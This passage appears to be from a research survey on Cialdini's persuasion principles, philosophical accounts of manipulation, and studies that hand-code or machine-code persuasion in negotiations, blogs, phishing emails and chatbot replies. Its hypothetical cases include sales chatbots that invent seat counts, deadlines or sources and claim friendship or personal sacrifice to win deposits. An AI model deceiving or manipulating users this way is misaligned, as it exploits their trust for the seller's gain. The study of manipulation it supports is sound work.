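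Cialdini argues for honesty largely on the grounds that dishonesty harms the firm. *The Hidden Costs of Organizational Dishonesty*, a 2004 MIT Sloan Management Review article he wrote with Petrova and Goldstein, attributes the harm to a worse reputation, a mismatch between the firm's values and its employees' values, and increased surveillance. These lead to less repeat business, lower job satisfaction, and more resignations and theft by staff. He does not expect the threat to reputation to deter many people because, according to Entrepreneur, those who deceive customers think they will never get caught. According to *Ethical Use*, Margin Notes' summary of the ethics chapter in his book *Pre-Suasion*, he therefore emphasises poor performance, high turnover and fraud by employees, which harm the firm even if no outsider finds out about the dishonesty.

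These costs give a firm a reason to avoid counterfeit appeals, but they don't help anyone recognise one, and a lie that did the firm no harm would still wrong the customer. The costs also depend on employees feeling stressed by dishonest work or resigning over it. A chatbot that invents deadlines does neither, so the deterrent may be weaker when software does the selling, although the staff who write its instructions and read its transcripts would still know about the deception.

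### Five accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have tried to say directly what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, starts from ten tactics a person might use after failing to give someone good reasons, including charm, guilt, nagging, exaggeration and threats to sulk. It is hard to identify what these tactics have in common without also condemning ordinary tact.

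#### Bypassing reason

On one view, manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, as people imagine hypnosis or subliminal advertising does. Cialdini's "click, whirr" sounds like this, but a traveller who reads that two seats are left still compares fares and checks her diary. If influence must skip deliberation completely to count as manipulation, then a true appeal is never manipulative, however much pressure it puts on the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nothing done by Irving, the manipulator in its examples, would count either.

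A looser version counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation. This includes the traveller's rising panic, but also graphic warnings about smoking and a good suit worn to a job interview. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues instead that manipulators exploit our ability to respond to reasons rather than bypassing it. His view fits the example of the invented surgeons well, since the fake consensus works because the patient reasons sensibly in deferring to experts.

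#### Trickery

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A chatbot that invents a seat count gives the traveller a false belief, but even a true count can misdirect her attention, for instance if the chatbot mentions the two seats in every message while she is trying to work out whether she can afford the trip.

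Philosophers who share this approach disagree about the standard by which a belief counts as faulty. Noggle's 1996 version uses the manipulator's own standard, so a person manipulates someone by trying to give them a belief that he himself considers faulty. Others, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether the belief really is faulty. The difference matters for chatbots because they sometimes make up sources without anything resembling a plan to mislead. Such an error is hard to call manipulation on Noggle's version but could well count as manipulation by an objective standard.

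Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, rejects the view that manipulation is trickery, though he calls it the most influential account and grants that it handles many standard cases. The encyclopedia's main objection to this view is that nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail don't seem to trick anybody.

#### Pressure

Those tactics suggest a third account, which treats manipulation as a form of pressure between rational persuasion and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early example in 1986. A doctor makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. She isn't convinced she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Most philosophers who discuss pressure think it is only one form of manipulation, so the account does not have to explain lies.

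Whether a true appeal is manipulative depends on who creates the consequences of refusing. A chatbot that warns a taxpayer about a Friday filing deadline is only passing on a reason to act, because the tax office set the penalty for filing late. In the doctor's case, the consequence is the doctor's own displeasure, which has nothing to do with whether the drug works. A shop that sets a Sunday deadline for its own discount falls between the two. The saving is a real reason to buy this week, but the shop created it to make waiting expensive.

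In 2025 Noggle tried to unite trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure produces weakness of will, in which people act against their better judgement. On this view a real deadline becomes manipulative if it works by getting the customer to pay a deposit she thinks unwise. Shlomo Cohen doubts that all manipulative pressure operates through weakness of will. Giving in to a nagging friend does seem sensible when an evening of peace is worth more than winning the argument.

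#### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of or that defeats the assumptions they normally rely on to see what is going on. Two examples about drinking show how little this definition depends on whether people tell the truth. In the first, friends parade fine martinis in front of someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Susser and colleagues say this is not manipulation, since the drinker can see what the friends are doing and resist. In the second, friends who know that someone worries about gaining weight quietly share articles on the calories in alcohol where that person will see them. The influence is good for the drinker and nobody has said anything false, but Susser and colleagues call it manipulation because the friends hide their part in the decision.

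Susser and colleagues apply the same reasoning to public messages. Minnesota told its residents that 90% of them pay their taxes, to encourage the rest to do so. They call this true appeal to social proof plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state delivered it, because its purpose may have been hidden. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets are acceptable because smokers can easily guess why they are there. If the alcohol industry had secretly bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, the public would rightly feel manipulated by the same pictures.

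On this account, a chatbot that openly sells for an airline does not manipulate customers, however hard it presses a true seat count. The same statement would be manipulation if it came from an apparently neutral travel adviser that secretly earned commission. Many people will find the first conclusion hard to accept, because the definition also excludes open guilt trips and nagging. Susser and colleagues accept this consequence, arguing that someone who gives in to an open guilt trip has either faced an influence too strong to resist, which is coercion, or acted on bad reasons. It also seems odd that a salesman's trick should stop being an attempt at manipulation because the customer sees through it.

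They count someone as manipulated only if the influence affected that person's decision. This complicates work with transcripts, because evidence of that effect may be impossible to obtain. They therefore study "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate.

#### Indifference to reasons

Klenk identifies manipulation by looking at the manipulator instead of the target. On his account, a manipulator chooses a way of influencing someone without caring whether it reveals reasons for doing what the manipulator wants. He first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because he thought "careless" suggested laziness, whereas the typical manipulator is a clever schemer.

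On Klenk's account, a true appeal can be manipulative even when it applies little pressure. Suppose an airline tested fifty sentences and kept one about seats because it sold the most tickets. The sentence is true, but the airline would have kept it even if it had told travellers nothing useful, so it is manipulation on this account. Much ordinary advertising would also count, but Klenk does not treat all manipulation as wrong.

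The encyclopedia uses a similar example to ask whether a system can manipulate without intending anything. An algorithm tests different messages, keeps whichever gets more people to buy, and ends up with influences we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation needs no intention, and others that the algorithm manipulates only in a loose sense. Klenk's account applies directly, because the algorithm selects messages by their sales, without regard to reasons. We can also blame designers who took too little care over how their product would influence people.

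The table applies the five accounts to the seat message, using the strict version of the bypassing-reason account. In the last column, the traveller has asked for time to think and the chatbot keeps repeating the true count.

| Account | Forty seats, chatbot claims two | Two real seats, mentioned once | Two real seats, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No |
| Trickery | Yes | No | Yes, if her alarm becomes excessive |
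| Pressure | Not for this reason alone | No | Yes |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No, if she knows it sells for the airline | No, on the same condition |
| Indifference | Yes | Depends why the airline uses the message | Probably, since repeating it reveals nothing new |

All fifteen cells describe a scarcity appeal, so they share the same code, but the verdicts vary. To reach a verdict, someone would need to know how many seats there were, how the traveller reacted, what she knew about the chatbot and why the airline chose the sentence.

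Cohen would reject the yes-or-no format. He thinks no list of conditions defines manipulation, and that cases only resemble the clearest examples more or less closely. He also thinks manipulation is not even typically bad, since people constantly smooth over awkward moments by non-rational means. Anne Barnhill suggests that for practical purposes we can often skip the definition, identify the feature that provoked the complaint, and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem.

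### What a chatbot can truthfully claim about itself

A chatbot can accurately report what surgeons advise, what other customers bought, how many seats are left and what the user said earlier, just as a human clerk can. Liking, unity and reciprocity are harder to use truthfully because they often involve claims about the speaker. A human clerk might really like a customer, share her home town or have stayed late to help her, but it is much less clear that any of this could be true of a chatbot.

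Some appeals to unity are plainly false when a chatbot makes them, such as "we runners have to look after our knees". The best defence of unity is that "we" need not claim that the chatbot belongs to the group. A credit union's assistant that writes "we're owned by our members, like you" makes a true statement on the organisation's behalf, as a human employee might. "We" can also mean the two parties to a task, as in "we still have the last paragraph to fix". But shared identity normally matters because members of a group share its fortunes. A fellow runner who recommends bad shoes knows what sore feet are like and may have to face the buyer at the next race. The credit union's claim keeps some of this value because the members do own it, but a chatbot's claim to be a runner has none.

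Liking is less clear-cut, since part of it makes no claim about the chatbot's feelings. "Your second paragraph is much clearer than your first" is praise, and it can be accurate. "I really enjoy talking to you" does claim a feeling, and the argument against it is stronger than the argument for it. When a person says that she enjoys someone's company, the remark is informative because she wouldn't say it to everyone. If a chatbot writes it to every user, it tells none of them anything, whatever is going on inside the model. A defender could reply that nobody has shown that a language model has no states that play a role like enjoyment. Many users also know what they are talking to and read the sentence as a courtesy, like "Dear" at the top of a letter, although a chatbot has no need to write such a courtesy just before asking for a deposit.

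Klenk (2025), in *Ethics of Generative AI*, opens with a case that makes manipulation harder to separate from legitimate persuasion. A woman is talking to an old friend who has reassured her through a lost job and many doubts. The friend became "oddly forgetful and shallow" for a time, but somebody has since fixed that. The scene describes how a chatbot can seem to its user. Their history is real in one sense, so "we got through that together" would not be a simple lie. But a company that can repair the friend's character can also change it in other ways, and the woman's trust gives her no protection against that. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people. Such a standard would suit claims of friendship, because the small social untruths we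 forgive in a shop assistant could reach millions of people who come back every day.

With reciprocity, the favour is often real. If a shop's chatbot writes a customer a free guide to back pain, she has a guide she didn't have before, and the shop paid for the computing. A charity's free address labels are still a gift even though they come with a request for money. However, people usually feel more indebted when the giver gave up more to help them. The chatbot makes no personal sacrifice to write the guide, and anything the customer gives in return, such as her email address, goes to the shop. The chatbot can therefore accurately say "The shop offers this guide free", but "I put a lot of work into this for you" is misleading because it suggests a personal sacrifice in order to create a personal debt.

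A real favour may still be manipulative. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry listed one among Irving's tactics: he first does Tonya a small favour so that she will feel obligated. The 2026 list leaves it out. The case is hard to classify because the favour is real, but Irving does it only to make refusal uncomfortable. The mattress chatbot's free guide raises the same doubt, and would do so even if it were excellent.

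### The principles as warning signs

The principles can still help identify manipulation. The best argument for them is that they show where deception would work well. People check less when a familiar cue is present, so a false claim about experts or stock can persuade them more than one about delivery times. Cialdini gives consumers similar advice about scarcity. Because the excitement of competing for a bargain makes it hard to think, he tells them to treat that excitement as a signal to stop and ask whether they want to own the thing or to use it. Someone reviewing transcripts can likewise treat a code as a reason to stop and check the facts behind the appeal.

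How well this works depends on how much more often a code appears in manipulative messages than in legitimate ones. The relation is a standard result in probability:

$$\frac{P(M \mid C)}{P(L \mid C)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(C \mid M)}{P(C \mid L)}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 chatbot replies are manipulative. If a narrow scarcity code appears in 40 of those 50 and in 95 of the 950 legitimate replies, then 40 of the 135 coded replies are manipulative. That is about 30%, compared with 5% of the whole set, so a reviewer who reads only the coded replies saves a lot of time. A broad liking code that counts every thank-you might also appear in 40 of the manipulative replies, but in 570 of the legitimate ones. Only 40 of the 610 coded replies, or under 7%, would then be manipulative, so the code would hardly help.

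Nobody can estimate these numbers for real chatbots without first deciding which replies are manipulative, and the five accounts would differ on this. A project could avoid much of that dispute by following Barnhill's suggestion and checking for one specific fault, such as an invented fact.

The codes also miss some manipulative tactics. A coder using Cialdini's principles would clearly label only one of Irving's ten tactics, charm, which counts as liking. The coder could argue for labeling two or three others, such as the threat that Tonya's friends will disapprove. Exaggeration, guilt, fear and nagging have no code of their own, so a transcript of a chatbot using all four could have no labels.

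## Human coders on human and chatbot text

In 2010, people coding hostage negotiations for a project at the Naval Postgraduate School in California found persuasion that fitted none of Cialdini's principles. According to AcaWiki's summary of the project's 2011 paper, *A microtext corpus for persuasion detection in dialog*, the researchers chose hostage negotiations because tweets, text messages and chat rooms contained few direct attempts to persuade. Even in the negotiations, fewer than 12% of the 18,847 utterances were persuasive.

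### Revising a codebook until coders agree

In *Persuasion detection in conversation*, Gilbert (2010) describes two rounds of coding on 37 transcripts. On transcripts of more than 200 utterances, the average kappa was about 0.41 in the first round and 0.78 in the second.

According to AcaWiki's summary of the thesis, *Persuasion detection in conversation*, three annotators in the first round could give each turn any of Cialdini's six principles or the label "reason". If a turn contained several kinds of persuasion, they ranked the kinds by importance. After that round, they dropped "reason" because it was too hard to apply, added "other" for persuasive utterances outside Cialdini's list, and improved the definitions and examples. They also became more consistent about tagging the hostage takers, who were often trying to persuade the police.

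The label "reason" caused trouble because almost any appeal gives some sort of reason, so it overlapped with all the other labels. If a negotiator says, "Put the gun down and you can see your daughter tonight," one coder might call this a reason, another might call it reciprocity because it offers a trade, and a third might leave it blank because no principle quite fits. With "reason" gone and "other" available, a coder who recognised persuasion but no principle had one obvious label to use.

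Some of the improvement may have had little to do with the new rules. Removing the hardest label raises the average even if coders get no better at the remaining ones, and the coders had also completed a full round of practice. Because these changes happened at the same time, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

A single kappa for all the labels can also be fairly high when coders can barely tell the principles apart. The 2011 version of the codebook split commitment from consistency, which made eight persuasive labels plus "no persuasion". Imagine two coders who always agree on which 12% of utterances are persuasive, but then choose among the eight labels at random. They agree on 0.88 + 0.12/8 = 0.895 of the utterances. Chance agreement is 0.88² + 8 × 0.015², or about 0.776, so

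$$\kappa = \frac{0.895 - 0.776}{1 - 0.776} \approx 0.53$$

On the same assumptions, coders would reach 0.78 if they chose the same principle for only about 59% of the persuasive utterances. If they sometimes disagreed about which utterances were persuasive, they would need to agree on the principle more often than that.

Coders who agree on one kind of conversation may not agree on another. Ortiz (2010), in *Machine learning techniques for persuasion dectection in conversation*, trained software on the same labels and found that the transcripts from the Waco siege in Texas differed significantly from the rest. The words least predictive of persuasion in the corpus include "jesus", "christ" and "seals", which presumably come from long religious discussions at Waco. Chats about health or grief might likewise differ in unexpected ways from the sales chats used to tune a codebook.

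An overlapping team had much the same experience with blogs. In the pilot for *Believe Me—We Can Do This!* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2011), coders reached a kappa of only 0.4. They confused expressing an opinion with trying to persuade, and often couldn't tell what a blogger intended. They also struggled to separate attempts to change a belief from attempts to change an attitude; "smoking is bad for your health", for example, could be either. Under new guidelines, coders looked for text that justified a claim and marked only "blatant persuasion", where the writer's intention was clear. Agreement on the training posts then rose above 0.8.

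In both projects, agreement rose partly because the researchers stopped asking coders to make the hardest distinctions. This is a sensible way to build a codebook, but it changes what the codes count. A rule about blatant persuasion, for example, leaves out a chatbot that steers a user gently without any obvious intention to persuade.

### Why consistency was easier to code than scarcity

Eight annotators read 25,048 posts from 40 blogs for Anand and colleagues. Only 457 of the posts (1.8%) contained an attempt to persuade, and the annotators agreed well on which ones did, with an alpha of 0.84. For each tactic on a longer list, they also marked the shortest passage that contained it, whether or not the post as a whole was persuasive. The table gives the tactics closest to Cialdini's principles.

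| Blog label | Closest principle | Passages | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Commitment and consistency | 53 | 0.84 |
| Popularity | Social proof | 114 | 0.80 |
| Favours and debts | Reciprocity | 55 | 0.72 |
| Empathy | Liking, loosely | 94 | 0.71 |
| Important people | Authority | 57 | 0.63 |
| Scarcity | Scarcity | 11 | 0.40 |

Anand and colleagues suggest that coders agree more when a tactic is expressed in particular words. The label for consistency covered mentions of keeping promises or commitments, which people tend to express in a few stock phrases. Empathy, which meant getting the reader to share someone's emotional perspective, has no stock phrases. The label for important people covered bosses, experts and trend-setters, so coders had to decide whether a person was important enough to count.

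The small number of scarcity passages can explain at most part of the label's low alpha. Coders found only 31 passages that associated a view with a good or bad person's traits, yet their alpha for that label was 0.89, the highest of all. The scarcity label merged rarity with urgency and opportunity, which may have made it harder to apply.

The figure of 0.40 is very uncertain. More than one annotator coded only about 20% of the posts, so if the scarcity passages were spread evenly, just two or three of the eleven would have had a second annotator. On the same assumption, the 0.84 for consistency would rest on about ten passages. These are too few to conclude that scarcity is inherently hard to code, especially in a sales chat, where "only two left" is much easier to spot than a scarcity appeal in a personal blog.

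The rarity of persuasion also seems to have affected how the coders judged it. Anand and colleagues reviewed the posts that coders had labeled persuasive but their software had missed. They found that 16% were strongly worded opinions or personal statements with little or no justification, which should not have passed the test of blatant persuasion. Three annotators had accepted many of them. The researchers suspect that coders lowered their standards after reading so many posts with no persuasion. Agreement coefficients cannot detect this if all the coders drift in the same direction.

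Consistency and popularity were among the labels coders agreed on most, but neither helped much to separate persuasive posts from the rest. Bloggers can mention a promise or a popular opinion without trying to persuade anyone.

### What agreement means for phishing emails

Phishing emails impersonate a bank, employer or other trusted sender to get people to click a link or give away a password. Since they all ask for something, coders find appeals in them far more often than in blogs. *Towards Automatic Principles of Persuasion Detection Using Machine Learning Approach* (Bustio-Martínez, Herrera-Semenets and colleagues, 2024) is probably the best study of emails hand-coded by principle. Three trained coders labelled 1,113 emails without seeing each other's answers. They used a list by Ana Ferreira and colleagues, which merges Cialdini's principles and two lists of scam techniques into five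 categories.

Authority was the most common category, appearing in 61.2% of the emails. Distraction, which Bustio-Martínez and colleagues treat as equivalent to scarcity, appeared in 18.1%, and the combined category of commitment and reciprocity in 12.7%. Social proof appeared in 5.5%, and the category that combines liking, similarity and deception in 3.5%.

The reported agreement of 94.75% probably means that at least two of the three coders chose the same label. A label needed a majority, and the authors decided the other 5.25% of cases, where the coders had reached no consensus. The final dataset contains 1,123 labels for 1,113 emails, which suggests that coders usually recorded only the strongest principle. If three coders picked one label per email at random, at the rates above, at least two would agree on about 80% of the emails. The real coders clearly did better than chance, but by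 less than the 94.75% figure suggests.

*A Temporal Analysis of Persuasion Principles in Phishing Emails* (Zielinska, Welk and colleagues, 2016) stayed closer to Cialdini's own list. Two reviewers answered a questionnaire about each of 887 emails from the archives of three American universities, and agreed on an average of 87% of answers per item. Many of the features were almost always absent; 98% of the emails, for example, did not mention anyone the recipient knew. Two reviewers who each answered "none" for a random 98% of emails would agree on 96% of them by chance.

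The reviewers filled in a questionnaire about visible features, each assigned to one or more principles. This made their task easier, but some of the assignments are hard to defend. A request to click a link counted towards authority, commitment and reciprocity. Unusual fonts and mistakes in spelling or grammar counted towards liking. Grammar mistakes appeared in 81% of the emails, and Zielinska and colleagues note that they could make recipients suspicious.

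This may help to explain why phishing studies disagree about which principle is most common. Zielinska and colleagues adapted their questionnaire from a study by Ferreira's team, who had coded 52 emails and found liking most common. In another study they cite, of 207 emails, authority and scarcity were most common. *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (van der Heijden and Allodi, 2019) found mostly consistency and scarcity, and very little liking, in emails aimed at a European financial organisation's customers. Its results came from software trained on 99 emails that one author had labelled, and the other author relabelled only 20 of these. The emails came from different places, so scammers may really have used different tactics, but the definitions differ enough to produce much of the disagreement on their own.

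Coders agree most when they don't have to name a principle. In *Phishing Codebook* (2024), two coders recorded features such as the greeting, the company named as sender and any threatening language, though the second coder read only the last 50 emails, a tenth of the set. The average kappa was 0.93, with 0.96 for threats and 0.80 for signs of urgency. The researchers attribute this agreement to their deliberate choice of highly noticeable features. A coder who marks "Your account will be closed" as a threat doesn't have to decide whether it works through authority or scarcity. Someone still has to make that decision to relate the results to Cialdini's principles, and a bad decision affects every email, as the example of the fonts shows.

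Studies of phishing alone can't show whether a principle is a warning sign, because that depends on how often it also appears in legitimate email. Van der Heijden and Allodi doubt that the principles can distinguish the two kinds of email, since anyone trying to influence behaviour will use some version of them. *Spanish phishing and legitimate email dataset with technical and psychological annotations* (Bustio-Martínez, Fuentes-Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could test this. Three coders labelled 731 phishing emails and 664 legitimate ones for the same five categories. They also briefly justified their labels, so researchers can check whether two coders who both chose authority were reacting to the same thing.

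### Chatbots told to persuade

*Mind What You Ask For* has the largest set of hand-coded chatbot replies in this group. The researchers used 12 models from 2024 or earlier: four OpenAI GPT models, four Anthropic Claude models, two Meta Llama models and two Mistral models. They prompted the models to change someone's mind about controversial topics such as abortion, the death penalty, illegal immigration and climate change. Each prompt specified the person's gender and personality, and whether the arguments should be emotional or rational.

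Four researchers with backgrounds in psychology, sociology and AI then read a random tenth of the replies, 517 in all. At least three had to see a principle for it to count. On this rule, the rates were:

- social proof: 59%
- authority: 45.6%
- commitment and consistency: 41.8%
- liking: 27.1%
- scarcity: 8.3%
- reciprocity: 1.9%

These percentages add up to about 184%, so the average reply contained nearly two principles. Reciprocity appeared in only about ten replies, but each reply was a single message, which leaves little room for it.

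Replies to emotional prompts contained more commitment, liking, social proof and scarcity, while replies to rational prompts relied on authority, usually alongside social proof. The differences were statistically significant for every principle except reciprocity. The researchers suggest that an emotional appeal draws on warmth, the reassurance of company and the reader's existing values, whereas a rational one draws on research and institutions.

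The researchers also ran the replies through software that counts words by psychological category. Replies to emotional prompts contained more words associated with thinking and insight, and fewer angry words, than replies to rational prompts. These measures are crude, since a word such as "think" can appear in a bad argument, but they suggest that the models added emotional appeals to their arguments instead of replacing the arguments with them.

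*Mind What You Ask For* reports no kappa, alpha or even raw percentage of agreement between its four judges. Kappa would have suited the material, because social proof and authority each appeared in roughly half the replies, and kappa works well for codes that common. Without a measure of agreement, readers can't tell whether all four judges agreed on the replies behind the 59% for social proof or whether one of them regularly dissented.

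The three-of-four rule affects some principles more than others. Suppose each judge independently notices an obvious appeal 90% of the time. At least three of the four will notice it in about 95% of the replies that contain it. If each judge notices a subtler appeal only 60% of the time, at least three will notice it in about 48% of those replies. The rule is good at keeping out false alarms, but it can make an easily missed principle look about half as common as it is. Liking and reciprocity may well have been undercounted for this reason, since they often depend on tone or on the order of events.

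The results for individual models are even less reliable. With 12 models and two kinds of prompt, each combination had only about 22 coded replies, and Claude 3 Sonnet produced no emotional replies. GPT-3.5 used only commitment in response to emotional prompts, and Claude 3 Sonnet used only authority in response to rational ones. These may be real tendencies, but a few more replies could easily have changed these results. The paper also lists scarcity as Claude 3 Opus's main principle under rational prompts in one place, and authority and social proof in another.

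The researchers also collected replies to a neutral prompt, which told the models to persuade but didn't mention emotion or reason. They analysed these only with the word-counting software. The rates above therefore describe older models that were told to persuade and how to do it. They don't measure how often chatbots use social proof when answering ordinary requests, such as for a recipe.

### Chatbots asked for advice

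Israelsen and colleagues' study of religious advice, published in May 2026, came closer to ordinary use. In each prompt, an imaginary user said they had belonged to one religion all their life, felt drawn to another and wanted the model's thoughts. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone. Twenty models answered a prompt for every ordered pair of 14 religious groups (including atheists and agnostics), which gave 3,640 replies.

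Israelsen and colleagues hand-coded 28 of the chatbot replies. They found commitment and consistency in 23, authority in 17, social proof in 9 and liking in 7. They found no reciprocity, scarcity or unity. Every reply showed some sign of at least one principle. On their own, these counts suggest that chatbots routinely use Cialdini's principles even when nobody tells them to.

The way the researchers chose the text makes that conclusion much weaker. A language model first scored every reply from 1 (strongly discouraging the change of religion) to 7 (strongly encouraging it), and the researchers then took four replies at each score. So 16 of the 28 replies had scores of 1, 2, 6 or 7, which the researchers class as strongly persuasive. Such replies were much less common in the full set. Grok 4.20 was unusual in that more than 20% of its replies were strongly persuasive for every religion. The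 sample was meant to test the scoring, and taking equal numbers at each score was a good way to do that, but it gives persuasive replies far too much weight in a base rate.

The researchers looked for Cialdini's principles only in the passages that six human raters had highlighted as most influencing the scores they gave. The counts so obtained describe the parts of a reply that seemed to push the user one way or the other. A compliment in the opening line would not be counted if no rater thought it had affected the score.

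One author assigned the principles shown in the published excerpts, and the paper gives no agreement figure for any of the codes. The figure for the six raters is very high, at 0.96, but it measures how consistently they scored encouragement on the seven-point scale. Two people can agree that a reply is discouraging but disagree about whether it discourages through authority or social proof. The raters also knew the study was about bias, which the researchers acknowledge may have influenced them.

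The zero counts are weaker evidence than they seem. If scarcity appeared in 8.3% of religious advice, the same rate as in *Mind What You Ask For*, a random sample of 28 replies would contain none about 9% of the time. Few people would expect a chatbot to appeal to scarcity in religious advice anyway.

### Citations that count as authority

Authority was one of the two most common principles in both chatbot studies, and in both it included citing evidence. *Mind What You Ask For* says that rational prompts produced so much authority because the models relied on "facts, research, and the authority of scientists or institutions". In one excerpt that Israelsen and colleagues coded for authority, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a user that Jehovah's Witnesses "have a well-documented history of failed prophecies".

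Neither coding procedure included checking whether such statements were true. A reply would get the code "authority" whether it cited a real study of the death penalty or an invented one.

This makes the effect of rational prompts impossible to interpret on its own. More appeals to authority could mean that the models supported their claims better, or that they more often claimed support they didn't have. Authority appeared in about 236 of the 517 replies. Someone could have looked up the sources cited in those replies and recorded which were real, though this would have been tedious.

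### Comparing the rates

The table brings together the rates from the two chatbot studies and the study of 1,113 hand-coded phishing emails.

| Principle | *Mind What You Ask For*, 517 replies | Israelsen and colleagues, 28 replies | Bustio-Martínez and colleagues, 1,113 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | 59% | 32% | 5.5% |
| Authority | 45.6% | 61% | 61.2% |
| Commitment and consistency | 41.8% | 82% | 12.7%, with reciprocity |
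| Liking | 27.1% | 25% | 3.5%, with similarity and deception |
| Scarcity | 8.3% | 0% | 18.1%, as distraction |
| Reciprocity | 1.9% | 0% | Counted with commitment |
| Unity | Not coded | 0% | Not coded |

The table isn't enough to conclude that chatbots mostly use social proof and scammers mostly use authority. The phishing coders seem to have given most emails one label, which would hide social proof whenever authority was stronger. Israelsen and colleagues counted suggestions such as reading a holy book as commitment, which probably accounts for much of their 82% figure for that principle. The two 61% figures for authority match only by coincidence, because they cover different kinds of authority. A phishing email usually borrows the power of a bank or employer, while the religious advice cited scholars and scripture.

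No project covered here applied the same codebook to both human and chatbot text. A fair comparison would have people and chatbots answer the same question, then give the mixed answers to coders who didn't know which were which. Coders might still guess the source from the style, but they would apply the same rules to both.

Comparisons within a study are more trustworthy. The same four judges applied the same definitions to the emotional and rational replies in *Mind What You Ask For*, so an overly broad definition of authority would have affected both sets. The main remaining problem is that judges could usually tell which prompt had produced a reply, and may have looked harder for the principles they expected. Hand coding can therefore give decent evidence that changing a chatbot's instructions changes which appeals it makes, but it can't show whether those appeals worked. Israelsen and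 colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results and call for research on how users respond.

Human coders are still the best source of examples for improving a codebook, because they can explain why a passage was hard to classify. But they are slow, and rare codes take the most work. The four judges in *Mind What You Ask For* made 12,408 yes-or-no decisions (517 replies × six principles × four judges) and found about ten cases of reciprocity. At that rate, a researcher who wanted a hundred cases would need more than 5,000 replies and about 126,000 decisions. That workload is a strong incentive to give the codebook to a language model instead.

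## Language models as coders

Researchers give a language model the same codebook that a human coder would use. They put its definitions, examples and exclusions in a prompt, add the turn they want coded, and ask for the label in a format that software can read. They repeat this for every turn, and then people check a sample of the labels, because the model's answers look equally tidy whether or not it applied the rules correctly.

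### From codebook to prompt

*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (April 2026) used three freely downloadable language models (Alibaba's Qwen3, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Microsoft's Phi-4) to label dialogues with codes that come partly from Cialdini. The dialogues were between people on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, where one person tried to persuade another to give part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. Each model labelled the 10,600 persuader turns in 1,017 dialogues. The prompt contained the turn, up to five earlier turns, and the full list of 41 strategies in 11 categories, with definitions. The model picked a category and then one strategy within it.

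These choices affect the counts. With a window of five turns, a model can't connect a request to a favour from eight turns earlier, so it will miss some reciprocity. Liking is also listed under "Call to Action", so a model has to class a compliment as a call to action before it can label it as liking. This may be why Qwen3, the main coder, found liking in only 11 turns. It labelled just 7 turns as "authority" but another 683 as "credibility appeal", many of which a coder using Cialdini's list would probably call authority. Scarcity appeared only twice, which is more plausible because a charity isn't selling anything in limited supply.

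The models agreed only moderately. Kappa between pairs of models was 0.38 to 0.54 for strategies and 0.44 to 0.62 for categories. All three models chose the same strategy for 34.1% of turns. Kappa was higher, at 0.66 to 0.75, when the models only had to separate persuasion from conversation management, such as greetings. Like human coders, they recognised persuasion more easily than they identified its type.

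### Reciprocity, guilt and donations

Because the dialogues record who donated, the researchers could compare the labels with the results. Overall, 53.6% of the dialogues ended in a donation. The rate was 72.2% for dialogues that Qwen3 labeled as using reciprocity and 52.2% for the rest. For dialogues it labeled as using guilt induction, which is not one of Cialdini's principles, the rate was 32.7%, compared with 56.0% for the rest. The table shows how much these gaps depend on the model.

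| | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small-3.2 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues labelled for guilt | 104 | 35 | 36 |
| Difference in donation rate with guilt (percentage points) | −23.3 | −23.0 | −23.9 |
| Difference in donation rate with reciprocity (percentage points) | +20.1 | +5.8 | +10.4 |

The guilt gap is surprisingly stable, given that the three models agreed on the guilt label for only 16 dialogues. The reciprocity gap has the same direction with each model's labels, but with Mistral's it is too small to be statistically significant.

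Neither gap shows that the strategy changed anyone's decision. Persuaders chose their strategies after hearing how the other person was responding, and someone who has just heard a refusal has more reason to try guilt. The timing fits this explanation. When guilt first appeared early in the dialogue, 45.9% of people donated, compared with 15.6% when it first appeared late. Only the late group's donation rate differed significantly from the rate in dialogues without guilt.

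Reciprocity has the opposite problem, as the researchers' example suggests: "That's great! Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself." This sounds like a reply to someone who has already agreed to give. A coder using a stricter codebook might also call it a trade, since the persuader gives only if the other person does.

The researchers tried to allow for this by adjusting for how positive and interested the other person sounded. The odds of a donation were still about 40% lower in dialogues with guilt. But guilt can itself make someone sound less positive, so this adjustment can't separate cause from effect. That would take an experiment that assigns some persuaders to use guilt and others to avoid it.

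The codes were also poor predictors of who donated. By one standard measure, the strategy categories accounted for about 1.5% of the variation. *A Computational Study of Persuasion in Dialogue*, a Princeton senior thesis from April 2026, reached a similar result on several dialogue datasets. It used language models to label Cialdini-inspired techniques and examined how reliable and consistent the labels were. The techniques and other features of the language had limited power to predict whether the speakers agreed, but they did vary with whether the speakers had been told beforehand to persuade, compromise or simply talk.

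Consistency is worth checking because a model that changes its label when asked again is unreliable. But consistent labels can still be wrong, as with human coders, and researchers can make a model more consistent just by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how much its output varies.

### What agents planned and what they wrote

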